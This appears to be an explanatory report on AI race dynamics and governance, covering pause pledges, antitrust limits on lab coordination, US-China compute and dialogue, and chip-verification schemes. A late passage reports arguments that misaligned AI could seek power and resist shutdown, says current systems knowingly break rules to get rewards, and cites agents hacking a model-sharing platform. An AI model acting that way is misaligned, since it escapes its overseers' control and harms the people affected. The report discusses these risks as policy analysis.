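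Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Time reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That condition will be hard to meet because the industry's leader changes monthly.

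If only one company paused, that would also do little to slow construction while chips are scarce. If Anthropic cancelled an order for compute, Amazon and Google could sell it to other customers who are already waiting. In the earlier two-company example, a company that holds back while its rival builds earns 2 instead of 6, and the rival earns 14.

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to stop.

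The critics have a point about the pledge, because a promise to pause alone matters only when rivals are not pausing. Dropping it because rivals carry on defeats its purpose. Lawmakers would also find it hard to dismiss a leading lab as self-interested if it gave up revenue to pause. But the lab could probably do this only once, and it would have less money and influence afterwards.

### Companies together

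Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the labs could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work does not have to wait for one. Both could be right, depending on what the labs discuss. Competitors can usually share research on how to test a model. Agreeing to train smaller models or buy fewer chips is much riskier, because antitrust law is strict about agreements between competitors to limit output.

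Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition. AI labs that agreed to build less could expect a similar ruling.

Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between labs to limit output, because the labs would probably earn more while their customers paid more. An outsider would have trouble telling whether such an agreement was meant to protect the public or to raise prices.

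On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and executives can say similar things in public without one. The companies also kept adding compute, which makes a pact to slow down less plausible. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage executives from talking to one another.

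In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, the labs would know what the government was unlikely to prosecute, but they would need Congress to protect them from private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

Even a lawful pact would be fragile, since any company that stayed out could buy the chips the members gave up.

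### A national law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

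The narrower ban would leave companies free to build data centers for customers. State and local limits on data centers affect construction more directly.

The usual objection to such laws is that China would overtake the United States. President Trump has put the stakes as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote, and his administration cites the danger of losing ground when it opposes regulation. The strength of the objection depends on how much a law would slow American companies. If the United States has *R* times as much compute as China, and the two stocks grow by factors of *g*<sub>US</sub> and *g*<sub>CN</sub> a year, China draws level after

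$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g_{CN} - \ln g_{US}}\ \text{years}$$

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the United States had 70% of world compute and China had 15%, which makes *R* about 4.7. China's official total grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, but its target for 2030 implies growth of only 1.4-fold a year.

| American compute | China grows 2.8-fold a year | China grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
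| Stops growing | level after 1.5 years | level after 4.6 years |
| Doubles each year | level after 4.6 years | never draws level |

These times are rough estimates, because the shares date from 2025 and the Chinese figures count older chips. They also assume that the United States keeps its export controls. Without those controls, Nvidia would have a strong incentive to sell China the chips that American builders could no longer use.

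Chinese labs could match American models sooner than China could match American computing capacity. Their models are about seven months behind, so if American labs stopped training altogether, Chinese labs might catch up within a year. They would probably need somewhat more than seven months, because they would have no newer American models to copy. The risk of China catching up is therefore a serious objection to a long, complete pause, but a much weaker one to rules that delay each model by a month or two.

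### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents.

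Trump and Xi Jinping approved the channel at their summit in Washington later that week, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one still uses "AI". The US promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026".

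The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, reported no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the working-level contacts could make relations more durable. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a risk that both countries share, but also saw competition as an obstacle to addressing it.

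Trump and Xi had both rebuffed calls from inside the American tech industry for slower development, according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. Xi wanted safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but he would also lose less from international limits, because they would restrain the leading country first.

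In October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). When they met there on November 19, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two leaders had not changed their positions on wider rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned such rules could harm innovation.

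Bessent said afterwards that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, reported by AsiaOne, he said American labs had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models. He evidently sees no conflict between reducing the risk of an accident and building as fast as before.

The incident channel is still mostly an idea. Bessent wants it to let each country promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 24 the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as set for that month, and neither government seems to have announced any results since. In the accompanying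 article, Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Checking an agreement

A warning channel needs no inspectors, because each country reports on itself. A limit on compute would need them. Suppose the two builders in the earlier example are countries that have agreed to hold back, which is worth 10 to each. A country that cheats without being caught gains *W*. If the other side finds out in time, it starts building too, and the cheat gets only 6. Cheating does not pay as long as the chance of discovery, *q*, satisfies

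$$q > \frac{W - 10}{W - 6}$$

With the earlier payoff of 14 for building alone, inspectors need to catch a cheat more than half the time. If a government believes the winner of the race will dominate the world and puts *W* at 50, inspectors need to catch a cheat more than 91% of the time. People who believe this will therefore demand much better inspection than people who don't.

Satellites can already find the largest sites, but Epoch AI's high estimate of the compute at Horinger was about four times its low estimate, a range far too wide for enforcing a precise limit. Satellites also can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and they could miss a small site altogether. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips, which would draw about 3 MW at Horinger's power use per chip.

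Inspectors could instead record chips as they leave the factory, since only a few companies make advanced processors and the memory they need. They could later check that each chip is where its owner declared it to be. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to track. Analysts can't reconcile the reported 600,000 Nvidia H200s stored in Hong Kong with Nvidia's accounts, even though those chips were exported under license.

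Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are doing in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could use them to confirm that the saved copies came from the run the developer had declared. They would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of a site's chips were doing forbidden work and inspectors checked *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one would be

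$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of the chips were being used to break the rules, checking 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding one. Inspectors can check only the chips they know about, so they would also need a reliable count.

Rendall and colleagues see verification as a key issue for any such agreement, along with whether states would accept the monitoring it required. An inspector who could confirm what a data center was training might also learn commercial or military secrets. They add that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Monitoring large data centers would then no longer be enough, so an agreement based on it would only delay the problem.

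### Whether a lead buys safety

Rendall and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that racing to superintelligence could end with the United States being overtaken, a war, or people losing control of AI.

They argue that at most one country can win the race, and that the one that started it could be overtaken. The American lead in chips makes this the least pressing danger for now. But they doubt that China is racing yet, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

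Faster military AI could lead to war by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A country falling behind might also let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to automate a retaliatory launch, is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could both expect to win the same war. If one of them seemed close to superintelligence, the other might attack first. The three authors admit this might not happen, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They worry more about Taiwan, where a race for chips could make an existing dispute worse.

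They consider loss of control potentially far worse than either. An AI system with goals that differ from its developers' would have reasons to gain power and resist being switched off, whatever those goals were. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The three authors also see early signs in current systems that knowingly break rules to get a reward, and cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Building powerful AI is quicker without the safety work, so a race rewards developers who skip it. A race also encourages secrecy and makes joint research harder.

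Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sees the same danger but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a country with "a healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it for safety work, while a country only weeks ahead would not have time to spare. Anthropic makes a similar case for using chip controls to keep a lead.

Rendall and his co-authors would rather see cooperation now, beginning with safety research. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to have an accident. Similarly, a lab that learned how to control superintelligence would have good reason to tell its rivals.

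The two sides differ mainly over whether the leading country would use its lead to slow down and work on safety. Aschenbrenner assumes that it would. Rendall and his co-authors see little sign of this in an administration that wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about controlling it. Competition between American companies is another reason for doubt, because a lab with an American rival close behind can't slow down without risking being overtaken, even if it is well ahead of China. Washington would have to restrain all the American labs together, but opponents of such a law reject it because they want to protect the lead over China.
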